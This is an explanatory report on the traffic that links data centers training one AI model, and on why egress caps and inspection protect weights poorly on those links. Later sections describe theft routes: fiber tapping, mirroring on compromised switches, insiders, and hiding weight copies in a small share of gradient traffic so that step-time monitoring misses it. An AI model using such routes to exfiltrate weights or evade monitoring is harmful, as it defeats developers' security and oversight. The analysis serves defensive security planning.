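# Training traffic between data centers, and whether those links can be rate-limited or inspected to protect model weights

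## What is sent between sites when one model is trained in several places?

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running text and other data through it on tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and adjusting the weights slightly after each portion of data. Until a few years ago, all the chips training one model were usually in one building or on one campus. Since at least 2023, some developers have spread the training of a single model across several data centers or campuses, called sites, which must exchange data over fiber throughout the training.

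The connections between sites are a security problem because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. One defense is to limit how much data leaves the buildings that hold the weights, or to check what that data is. Neither is straightforward on a link that routinely carries updates about as large as the model itself.

### One training step, at one site and at two

At each step of training the chips take a batch, meaning a sample of the training data, and run it through the model. They compute a single number, the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the real data. Then they work backward through the model to find how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The result is the gradient, in effect a list of proposed changes with one number for each weight, so a model with a trillion weights has a gradient with a trillion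 entries. In its simplest form the update is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is a small step size that the developer picks. Real runs use more elaborate rules, which also keep running averages of earlier gradients, but they start from the same list.

The usual way to share this work between sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Because the shares contain different data, the sites compute different gradients, which they must average before updating their copies of the model. If the shares are equal in size, the average equals the gradient that one site would have computed from the whole batch, apart from rounding. Splitting the run therefore doesn't make the model worse, as long as the sites exchange gradients at every step.

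Suppose one particular weight stands at 0.50 and the step size is 0.1. Site A's data give a gradient of 0.2 for that weight and site B's data give −0.1. The average is 0.05, and both sites move the weight to 0.495. Had they skipped the exchange, A would have gone to 0.48 and B to 0.51, and each would have computed its next gradient from a different starting point. Keep that up for long enough and the developer has two models instead of one. (Some newer methods, DiLoCo among them, let the copies drift on purpose and reconcile them only now and then, which cuts the traffic.)

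Engineers call the averaging procedure an all-reduce. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) explain in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that every copy must wait for the slowest before the next step can begin, so one chip that runs 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. They reported that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok were all trained synchronously in this way, and they expected developers to start moving away from it. OpenAI and Microsoft had not done so by May 2026. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design for synchronous training in the two companies' largest clusters, and they have used it to train their latest frontier models.

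Depending on the software setup, the sites may send each other updated weights as well as gradients, which matters a good deal for theft. In the basic version, the sites send gradients, and each site updates its own copy of the weights. In a common memory-saving version, ZeRO stage 1, each participant keeps the optimizer's records for only a slice of the model. It receives the averaged gradient for that slice, updates the slice, and sends the updated weights to everyone else. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) treats both versions as options for training between data centers. If a developer ran the second version across two sites, a person who recorded both directions of the link for a single step would have a complete copy of the model. Recorded gradients are less useful to a thief because they give the changes without the starting point. However, a thief who already had an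 older copy and knew the update rule could use them to bring it up to date. A developer can also do the slicing inside each site and send only gradients between sites.

### Why only some kinds of traffic leave the site

Frontier training runs never use data parallelism alone. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that a model too big for one chip's memory has to be split across many chips, and that production runs combine several ways of splitting it. Most of these methods are impractical over long distances.

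Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several chips, which must combine partial results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Expert parallelism applies to models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, of which any given piece of text uses only a few. It places the experts on different chips, which must also exchange data in every layer. Patel and colleagues put the round trip through fiber between the US east and west coasts at 43.2 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays. A hundred-layer model that paused for one such trip per layer in each direction would spend more than eight seconds waiting over the two passes. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step.

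Pipeline parallelism can also run across sites. It cuts the model into consecutive blocks of layers, so one site might hold the first half and another the second. The first site sends its intermediate results, called activations, and the second returns the corresponding gradients. Chen and colleagues argue that this is generally the better choice between data centers, because the volume of traffic depends on how much text is being processed and how wide the layers are, not on the total number of weights. They are concerned with speed, but the arrangement would also have a security benefit, because neither site would hold the whole model and the link would carry no weights.

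Google's published accounts nevertheless describe data parallelism between sites, which is the arrangement that makes the link hard to control. Below, "synchronization link" means a connection that carries data-parallel updates, unless otherwise noted.

### Who trains across sites, and why

The main reason to train one model at several sites is electricity. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the company's November 2025 account of its new data centers, says it built a dedicated fiber network between sites because a single facility has limited power and space. Its companion piece, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, explains that the second training site is several states away from the first, despite the need for fast communication, because land and power are available there. These limits still applied a year later, when Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*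 that Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on "scale-across" networking, the industry's term for joining clusters in different places into one.

A single site can still be very large. Google Cloud announced in April 2026 that it could connect 134,000 of its TPU chips within one data center, and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. Araujo and colleagues likewise describe a design for clusters of well over 100,000 chips. Developers train across sites when even a site of that size is not enough, or when the chips they have are in different places.

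The clearest public evidence comes from Google's technical reports on its own models. *Gemini* (2023) describes how the company trained the largest of the first Gemini models on groups of chips called superpods in multiple data centers, with data parallelism between superpods and other kinds of splitting inside them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar training for a later model family, using synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Neither report gives the distances between the sites. Patel and colleagues found that Google had clustered its sites in Iowa and Nebraska within roughly 15 to 50 miles of one another, which suggests regional links more than continental ones, but they did not establish that Google trained Gemini there.

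OpenAI has confirmed less. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood transcribes a remark by Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, that the computing power for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so the team had to use "multicluster training". Those clusters could have been on the same campus. In a separate round-up of such statements, Lockwood quotes an OpenAI paper on power stabilization in which a large synchronous job may fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests more than one building but does not show how far apart the buildings are.

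Microsoft, by contrast, has publicly described a link between two training sites, but its announcement names no model trained across them. The company opened its Atlanta site in October 2025 and announced that a dedicated network connected it directly to the sister site in Wisconsin, so that the two could work on one training job. Both belong to a family of data centers that Microsoft calls Fairwater. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in the announcement that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". His statement shows the company's direction but is weak evidence about a finished model. The first data center at the Wisconsin site was still unfinished at the time of the announcement. Microsoft completed it around June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’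 in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Gemini 2.5 appears to remain the newest frontier model for which a developer has published a description of training across data centers.

*From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a case from outside the AI companies, joint training by the three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Each laboratory trains on its own data, which never leaves the premises, and exchanges model weights with a central server that combines the results. The weights travel through encrypted tunnels that each laboratory opens from its own side. The teams tested the system on unclassified scientific papers with a model of 8 billion weights, then moved it to larger classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and used it on proprietary data from all three laboratories. These models are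 small by frontier standards. The laboratories, which have unusually strict security rules, chose to keep the data on site and send the weights, whereas a frontier developer worried about theft would put keeping the weights on site first.

Academic groups have done the same on a smaller scale. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a proof of concept that trained one small model across three supercomputers with different hardware and different queues for computing time.

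### Two controls, and what they might stop

An egress cap is a hard limit on how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. It works best in hardware, where an intruder who has taken over the software cannot lift it. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, while most of what legitimately leaves a data center serving such a model is text, which is tiny by comparison. A cap can therefore let the text through and still make stealing the weights take a very long time.

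Content inspection means examining what a data stream contains, rather than its size or destination. On a synchronization link, an inspecting device would have to let genuine training updates through and block everything else, such as a copy of the weights disguised as an update. It would need access to the unencrypted data and a test that distinguishes genuine updates from other data.

With data parallelism, rate limiting or inspection would apply to a link between sites that both already hold the full weights. A transfer from site A to site B, even of the entire model, gives B nothing it lacks, whereas in a textbook data theft the thief is across a boundary from the secret. The danger here is that someone reads the data on the way, or that some of it ends up in a third place.

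Someone with access to the fiber could intercept traffic between sites by diverting part of the light in a cable and recording it. Long cables are difficult to guard, and Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for its AI network. Dedicated fiber carries no other customer's traffic, but it is not necessarily monitored along its whole length. A rate limit does not stop this kind of eavesdropping, because the eavesdropper copies only what the developer is already sending.

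Compromised network equipment is a more flexible tool for an attacker. Switches and routers commonly have a troubleshooting feature that duplicates traffic to a second port, and whoever controls the device can use it to send a copy of the stream elsewhere. The network Microsoft describes joins the Fairwater sites to earlier supercomputers and to the company's wider cloud, so this third destination need not lie outside the developer's own network. A limit on the total traffic leaving site A would not detect copying that happened further along, but a limit on the path to the third destination might.

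A compromised site poses a different problem, because an attacker who controls it already has the weights. Every site that joins a data-parallel run adds another full copy, with its own staff, suppliers and entrances, and the model is only as safe as the least secure site. The attacker still has to get the weights out of the site. The synchronization link is an attractive route because it is probably the highest-bandwidth connection leaving the building, and heavy traffic on it is normal. But it leads to another of the developer's sites, so the attacker also needs an accomplice or a compromised device along the route or at the far end to send the data onward.

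Insiders can supply that missing piece. A network engineer may be able to change a route or turn on traffic duplication without breaking into anything, and a member of the training team may be able to alter what the software sends. Controls on the link will not stop an insider who can walk out with a storage drive.

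## How much data does synchronization at every step move?

The traffic on a synchronization link depends mainly on how many weights the model has and how often the sites exchange gradients. For a model with a trillion weights, daily traffic can be thousands of times the model's size. Most of the calculation is multiplication, but it starts from how an all-reduce works.

### The volume of one exchange

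Suppose K sites each hold a gradient of size G and all need the average. In the crude method, every site sends its whole gradient to every other site. With 23 sites, each would send its gradient 22 times per step.

A ring all-reduce gets the same result with much less traffic. The sites form a circle, and each cuts its gradient into K equal pieces. In each round, every site sends one piece to the next site, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the running total on in the next round. After K − 1 rounds, each site holds the full sum for one piece. The sites then spend another K − 1 rounds passing these sums around the circle until every site has all of them, and divide by K to get the averages.

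Each round moves 1/K of the gradient and there are 2(K − 1) rounds, so

data sent by each site per step = 2 × (K − 1)/K × G

With two sites, each site sends the equivalent of one full gradient per step. This rises to 1.5 gradients with four sites and about 1.9 with 23, but never reaches 2. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the transfer time as 4P(N − 1)/(N × BW) seconds, where N is the number of participants, P is the number of weights and BW is the bandwidth in bytes per second. The 4 is the factor of 2 above multiplied by two bytes per weight.

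The amount of data sent between sites does not depend on the number of chips at each site, provided that the software averages gradients in stages. NVIDIA describes a version of this called hierarchical all-reduce. The chips within a site first combine their gradients, the sites then exchange the combined results, and each site distributes the final result to its own chips. A site with 100,000 chips therefore sends no more over the link than a site with 1,000 would for the same model.

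The amount of text in the batch doesn't change the size of the gradient either. But a bigger batch takes longer to process on the same hardware, so the exchanges come less often and the average data rate falls.

Running ZeRO stage 1 across sites does not change the total amount of data sent if everything travels at 16 bits, but with two sites, half of what each site sends would be updated weights.

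### An example with a trillion weights

Suppose a model with one trillion weights is trained across two sites, with 16-bit gradients and ten-second steps. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any developer's actual run.

The gradient takes up 2 terabytes, the same as a 16-bit copy of the model. Each site must therefore send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. Spread over ten seconds, that is 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. A day has 8,640 ten-second steps, so about 17 petabytes (17,000 terabytes) move each way per day. Over a 100-day run, the traffic each way would equal 864,000 copies of the model.

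Using 32-bit gradients or a five-second step would each double the result, and using 8-bit gradients would halve it. Mixture-of-experts models produce a lot of traffic for the amount of computing they need, because practically every expert receives some text in each batch and the sites have to average the gradients for all of them.

None of these changes alters the overall result much. Even with 8-bit gradients and a step of a full minute, each site would send 1,440 terabytes a day, 720 times the size of the 16-bit model. To send much less, sites must skip exchanges or compress them heavily, as DiLoCo and related methods do.

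### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, contains the most detailed public design for a much larger run. The run would train one model on 10 gigawatts of power, more than the largest US power plant can produce. The design places data centers next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million chips.

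The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, of which about 4 trillion are active for any given token (a word or piece of a word). It trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens. The length of a step depends on the batch size, which developers can't raise indefinitely because beyond a certain point a larger batch adds little to the quality of each update. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments and estimated that point at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. That estimate is far beyond the report's comparison, DeepSeek-V3, whose largest batch was 63 million tokens. If the real limit were lower, the sites would have to synchronize more often.

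Epoch AI then allowed each exchange to take up to 5% of the computing time, or about 250 milliseconds. A gradient for 72 trillion weights at 16 bits is about 1.15 petabits. The design sends half of the all-reduce traffic clockwise and half counterclockwise, so each link carries slightly less than one full gradient in each direction. At 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

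Each of these links could therefore carry the entire 144-terabyte model in about a fifth of a second. Any link fast enough to exchange gradients in a fraction of a second can send the weights just as quickly, because the gradients and weights are the same size.

Epoch AI estimated that such a network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 1% to the roughly $90 billion cost of constructing the data centers. The computers would cost another $150 billion.

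This is probably an underestimate, because the itemized costs leave out the optical transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back. At the assumed 800 gigabits per second per channel, each link would need 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 around the ring. If they cost $10,000 apiece (a guess, for scale), they would add about $3.5 billion. Even so, the network would cost only about 4% as much as the buildings, so a developer planning at this scale would have little financial reason to settle for slow links.

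Epoch AI presented the design as a stress test rather than a forecast. It assumed all the computing would go into this one synchronous run, whereas a real developer would use much of it for work that is easier to spread out, such as generating training data. Epoch AI also expected companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power.

### Links that exist or are under construction

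Ordinary connections between data centers are much slower. Palak and colleagues put most at a few hundred gigabits to a few terabits per second. The traffic in the trillion-weight example would fit on a link near the top of that range, but on a slower link the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

The time training spends waiting on the network depends on the software as well as the fiber. Palak and colleagues ran small training jobs on six chips in three data centers and added delay to imitate distance. With 40 milliseconds of delay, training ran more than 15 times slower than in a single data center, and communication took over 90% of each step. The main cause was that the standard software opened only one connection between each pair of machines. That connection's speed fell from 1,220 megabits per second at 10 milliseconds of delay to 293 at 40. Opening many connections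 at once raised the speed to 5 gigabits per second.

NVIDIA has shown that careful engineering can almost eliminate the penalty. In a 2025 test, it trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips split equally between Oracle data centers in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The two sites reached over 96% of the throughput of the same number of chips in one data center. Training used 49% of the chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 51% in one data center.

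The test used the hierarchical all-reduce and sent gradients in chunks while the chips were still computing. NVIDIA does not report the link's capacity. At 16 bits per weight, each exchange would have moved 680 gigabytes in each direction, which would take a little over five seconds at one terabit per second. The test used far fewer chips than a frontier run and a smaller model than many developers now train, but it is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 km need not slow synchronous training much.

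Microsoft's network is much larger. Scott Guthrie, who heads the company's cloud and AI business, said at its 2025 Build conference that its dedicated AI network supports up to 400 terabits per second. He was describing the whole network, so the capacity between any two sites may be lower. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reported a plan for over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits per second.

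Guthrie gave a higher figure for sites close together. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella* (2025), during a tour of the Atlanta data center, that another Fairwater site under construction nearby would join the same "one petabit network". The AI network would then connect both sites to Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* (2025).

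Meta has the largest published figures. *Building Prometheus* (Meta, 2026) reports that the layer of switches joining Meta's data centers and regions into large clusters can provide 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. That is about three to eight times the capacity in Epoch AI's hypothetical design. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, October 2026) also describes this layer as petabit-scale, and describes separate regional backbones for longer distances.

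Meta's numbers are capacities, not measurements of traffic, and the company does not say how far apart the regions are. Its first cluster of this kind, Prometheus, will occupy several buildings within one larger region. The chips cannot all use the links at full speed at once, because the networks inside the buildings can typically produce about 4.5 times as much traffic as their connections to this layer can carry.

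Google has published less about the links between its sites. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) gives a capacity of 47 petabits per second between two halves of a network inside one data center. Very large runs reach other sites over another network, Jupiter, for which it gives no capacity. The top of Meta's bandwidth range between two regions is about what Google provides within a single cluster of 134,000 chips.

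The table shows how long each link, running at full capacity, would take to send one 2-terabyte copy of the trillion-weight model. It leaves out the signal's travel time, about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km of fiber.

| Link | Capacity per second | Time to send 2 terabytes | Source of the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link between data centers | A few hundred gigabits to a few terabits | About 5 seconds to a minute | Palak and colleagues |
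| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 terabits | 80 milliseconds | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft's AI network | Up to 400 terabits | 40 milliseconds | Guthrie, 2025 |
| Neighboring Fairwater sites | 1 petabit | 16 milliseconds | Dwarkesh Patel |
| Hypothetical 10-gigawatt design | 6 petabits | 2.7 milliseconds | Epoch AI |
| A pair of Meta regions | 16 to 48 petabits | 0.3 to 1 millisecond | Meta |

### Average and peak rates

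Most of these links can carry far more traffic than the average rate in the example. A run that sends 1.6 terabits per second on average would use 0.4% of a 400-terabit-per-second link. Developers want the extra capacity because the traffic comes in bursts, and the chips may sit idle until a burst is over.

In the simplest kind of run, the sites compute for ten seconds without sending anything and then exchange everything at once. On a 400-terabit-per-second link, the exchange would take 40 milliseconds plus travel time. On a link that could carry only the average rate of 1.6 terabits per second, it would take ten seconds, doubling the length of each step. Epoch AI's links are also idle most of the time. They carry about 1.1 petabits every five seconds, an average of roughly 220 terabits per second, which is less than 4% of their capacity.

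Developers can reduce the peak by starting to send gradients before the computation ends. The backward pass works from the last layer of the model to the first, so developers can send the last layers' gradients while the chips compute the rest. If the backward pass took two-thirds of a ten-second step and the exchange were spread evenly over it, the example would need only 2.4 terabits per second.

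Real runs often can't spread it that widely. They tend to process a batch in many small portions and add up the gradients as they go, so the final totals become available only during the last portion. Epoch AI assumed no overlap between communication and computation, and called that assumption pessimistic. A developer who overlaps the two well could therefore manage with much less than 6 petabits per second.

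The bursts also complicate measurement. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) describes the traffic of training across sites as synchronized bursts combined with large, long-lived flows. Because of such patterns, Google now takes network readings at intervals of less than a millisecond to find short bursts that conventional 30-second monitoring usually misses, according to *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026).

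On the 400-terabit link in the example, average traffic over 30 seconds would be only 0.4% of capacity, even though the link had run at full speed three times in that period. Sending one extra copy of the model at full speed between two exchanges would take 40 milliseconds and raise that average to a little over 0.5%. Any figure for a link's normal rate, or any limit on that rate, therefore has to specify the measurement period. A limit that leaves room for a full day's traffic could still slow training badly if it applied to every second.

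### Checkpoints, datasets and other bulk traffic

Checkpoints, like gradients, are large files that can travel between sites. Developers regularly save these complete records of a run so they can restart it after a failure, and may keep copies at a second site. A checkpoint is larger than the model because it includes the optimizer's records. A common setup stores a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, or 12 bytes per weight.

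A checkpoint of the trillion-weight model is 12 terabytes, as much as each site sends in six steps. Copying one to the other site every hour would add 288 terabytes a day, less than 2% of the synchronization traffic. But unlike a gradient, each checkpoint contains the full weights.

Text training data is also small by comparison. At about 4 bytes per token, the more than 30 trillion tokens that Epoch AI cites for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth take up around 120 terabytes. The link in the example would carry that in ten minutes at its average rate. Even the 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's design would take up only about 8 petabytes, which a 6-petabit link could transfer in 11 seconds.

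Image and video datasets can be much larger. Koley and Singh calculate that moving one petabyte takes 22.2 hours at 100 gigabits per second and 0.7 hours at 3.2 terabits per second. But a dataset needs to cross only once, and the developer can send each site just the portion it will use, whereas the sites exchange gradients at every step until the run ends.

The same links also carry work unrelated to the training run. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that the company would use the connected Fairwater sites to train new models, generate data, and serve finished models. The amount and type of traffic on each fiber will therefore change as Microsoft switches its computers between jobs.

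## Why does a cap on outgoing data protect weights elsewhere but not on these links?

Limiting how fast data can leave a building can protect model weights because they are so much larger than the text a model sends its users. The same limit does little to protect most secrets worth stealing, such as a password, a private email or a company's source code, because they are small enough to fit through almost any connection.

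Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argued for exploiting this difference in his 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He proposed capping the data that leaves the servers running a model, with a limit low enough to keep the weights in even if an attacker has taken over every server.

### The case for a cap

To make the limit physical, Greenblatt sketched a building with a single entrance for people, power and data. Optical splitters on the outgoing fiber would feed several separate monitors, some made with different manufacturing processes so that one hardware backdoor couldn't disable them all. Even if all the monitors failed, the outgoing cable would be too slow to carry the weights quickly. A thief would then have to drill through a wall or smuggle out a storage device.

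The plan works only if the model's legitimate output is small compared with its weights. Greenblatt expected this to be true of a company's best model, because a company that spent far more computing power on running the model than on training it would probably do better to train a stronger one. He estimated that the best model would process at most 10 to 100 times as much text in use as it saw in training. Most of that would be text the model reads, which never has to leave. Using a standard rule of thumb for training (about 20 tokens per weight), he guessed that the model might write roughly as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights. The argument fits cheaper models less well, because they are smaller and write much more.

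He illustrated this with a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is 800 trillion tokens. If each token could be compressed to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. But a tenth of a bit is optimistic. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models and got below one bit per token, but Greenblatt doubted the method alone would get below a tenth. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model.

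Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply ensure that nobody steals the weights without breaching the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that serious work on compressing and restricting output would provide a useful defense even without a strong guarantee. He also wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

These odds apply to serving a model to users. Greenblatt thought training might allow even stricter limits, because a company could train in a separate data center from which almost nothing leaves, then physically carry the finished weights to the servers. That is right for a run at one site, but adding a second site changes training from the easiest case for a cap to the hardest.

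### The margin for text is already thin

By a rough estimate for early 2026, OpenAI outputs about 1 terabyte of text a day, and a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. A cap just high enough for the text would therefore allow the model's weights to be sent out in a day.

Other published figures suggest more text. OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those were output, at two bytes per token, the output would be 1.7 terabytes a day. Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025, which on the same assumptions gives nearly 7 terabytes a day, or 700 gigabytes for each of ten data centers. Google's total had doubled in two months, so the figure for early 2026 could be ten times higher. The output share and the number of data centers are both guesses. Still, the daily text from one data center and the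 weights of one model are plausibly both between 1 and 10 terabytes.

But a thief who used the whole allowance would make every customer request fail for a day, and someone would notice. A thief who used only 1% of it would need 100 days. Greenblatt argued that an attacker would probably have to hide the stolen data inside real answers, and that it is hard to hide much there without making the text odd enough for users to complain. He also suggested regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, which leaves its behavior unchanged but makes it harder to fit together pieces copied at different times.

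In practice a cap needs some headroom for busy hours, and a thief can use that headroom when traffic is low. Even so, a cap can turn a theft that would finish before anyone could react into one that takes days or weeks.

Compressing the text allows a tighter cap. In Greenblatt's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data center, and a weak model that the company can afford to lose runs both there and in an outer data center. The weak model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A technique called arithmetic coding then sends the strong model's actual choice using about

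−log₂(p) bits

where p is the probability the weak model gave to that choice. A token it considered 99% likely costs about 0.014 bits, and one it considered a one-in-a-thousand long shot costs about 10. The outer data center runs the same weak model, reverses the coding and sends the full text to the user.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured this compression on real chatbot conversations. An off-the-shelf small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding small components trained on particular topics, and choosing between them from the user's prompt alone, reduced it to 10%. Answers to math problems shrank to 3 to 4% when the strong model first rewrote them as briefly as possible, but the user then receives the rewritten answer, not the original.

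Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. The weak model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and only the strong model's replies cross the boundary. This reduces the traffic to between 0.06% and 0.4% of a full answer. But on easier tests, the method recovered only 23 to 72% of the problems that the weak model got wrong and a stronger one could solve, and on harder tests only 7 to 38%. Even those results overstate how well the method works, since the strong model could see the correct answer when it replied. On the easier tests, the weak model did nearly as well by answering its own questions.

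The tenfold saving is the more useful number. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, with 1 terabyte of text leaving each day, it would raise the minimum time for a theft from two days to about 20. But the compression works only if both ends compute exactly the same probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. A thief can compress the weights too, but they generally shrink less than text does.

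### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly described using controls of this kind. Its newest account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), lists setting computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default among the results of a company-wide security push that began in April. This rule restricts where data may go, complementing a limit on how fast it may leave. A synchronization link would have to be an exception to such a rule.

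Earlier in August, Anthropic published a risk report. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't identify which six.

Anthropic wrote in its February report, and again in an April 2026 risk update on its Mythos Preview model, that the limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". In both documents, Anthropic says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with novel methods.

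Anthropic made the first announcement in May 2025, when it introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. In the meantime, its security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft.

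These descriptions give no figure for the limit and don't discuss links between training sites. They show that a leading developer considers caps practical enough to use. But a warning triggered by unusual bandwidth works poorly on a synchronization link, where each site may routinely send 2 terabytes every ten seconds.

### The assumption in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want to make caps mandatory for the most sensitive models, and their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives the plainest statement of when a cap works. It is a first draft of what Security Level 5, or SL5, would require. The term comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and means security that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers.

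In their design, the protected weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and the organization sets that limit based on the model's size and the attackers it expects. The limit is meant to hold even if an attempted theft goes undetected and every other safeguard fails.

Thiergart and colleagues write that the control assumes "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". (Covered models are those that an organization decides need SL5 protection.) If this assumption is false, the draft requires alternative controls.

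They also suggest ways to keep the outputs small. An organization can move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out summaries instead of raw results. None of these helps much with gradients. The gradient from site A has to leave the site because site B, which needs it, is in another location. The gradient is already a summary of the work of every chip at site A, but it still has one number for each weight.

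Synchronization at every step breaks the assumption because a single required output is as large as the protected model. Thiergart and colleagues write that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules, which require any transfer too large for the cap to be sent on encrypted physical media.

### Why a larger model doesn't help

How well a cap protects the weights depends on the copy time, meaning how long a link running at its legitimate rate would need to carry one copy of them:

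copy time = size of the weights / legitimate rate

When a company serves text, the two quantities on the right are largely independent, because a model with ten times as many weights doesn't need ten times as many words to answer a question. If 1 terabyte of text leaves per day, a model with a trillion weights has a copy time of two days, and one with ten trillion has a copy time of 20 days. Demand for text may also grow, but for a given amount of text, a larger model takes longer to steal.

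On a synchronization link the legitimate rate contains the size of the model. Let P be the number of weights and T the length of a step in seconds. With 16-bit numbers, two sites and an exchange at every step, each site sends 2P bytes every T seconds, so

copy time = 2P / (2P / T) = T

P cancels out, so the copy time is one training step regardless of the model's size. In the trillion-weight example, that is ten seconds. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, the model is 72 times larger, but the copy time is about five seconds on each link because the steps are shorter.

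Under other assumptions, the time needed to copy the weights stays within about a factor of two of one training step. With many sites in a ring, each site sends nearly two gradients per step, which roughly halves the copy time for the site as a whole. Sending gradients at 8 bits doubles the time needed for a 16-bit copy, but a thief could round the weights to 8 bits and copy them in one step again. A bigger batch makes the step longer, but even a one-minute step gives a copy time of only a minute.

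Suppose a developer caps the link so that copying the weights would take at least 30 days. By the same equation, each exchange of gradients would also take at least 30 days, because the gradients are the same size as the weights. A 100-day run could complete only three exchanges, but the run in the example needs 864,000. Methods such as DiLoCo try to avoid this problem by making the copy time longer than a step.

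It is still worth capping every other connection out of both sites, because the synchronization link is then the only fast way out, and it leads to another protected building. Together, the caps act as a perimeter around both sites and the fiber between them. The weak point is that fiber, because the caps don't limit traffic that someone diverts between the buildings.

### What would a thief have to displace?

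Defenders of caps can reasonably reply that a thief who can't exceed the legitimate rate has to take capacity away from training. This delays gradients and slows down the whole run. Idle chips are expensive, so the developer has a strong reason to watch for delays. The link might then not need a strict cap, because the slowdown would alert the developer to a possible theft.

The reply is convincing when a company is serving text, as the failed customer requests show. On a synchronization link, its strength depends on how much traffic the thief must displace. The table shows how long it would take to steal the 2-terabyte model if legitimate traffic completely filled the permitted rate in both cases, so that every stolen byte displaced a useful one. This assumption is generous to the defender.

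| Share of traffic the thief takes | Serving 1 terabyte of text a day | Synchronizing at every ten-second step |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 days | 10 seconds |
| 10% | 20 days | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1% | 200 days | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5.5 years | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 55 years | 28 hours |

A thief who hides weights in a model's text output and stays below 1% of that traffic needs more than half a year to copy them, by which time the company may have replaced the model. On the synchronization link, 1% of the traffic is enough for a complete copy in 17 minutes. If the thief took 28 hours instead, each ten-second step would lengthen by about a thousandth of a second. Someone watching step times would be unlikely to notice this, given how much a congested network or one slow chip can affect them. Each copy delays the run by a total of one step, or about ten seconds, however long the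 thief takes.

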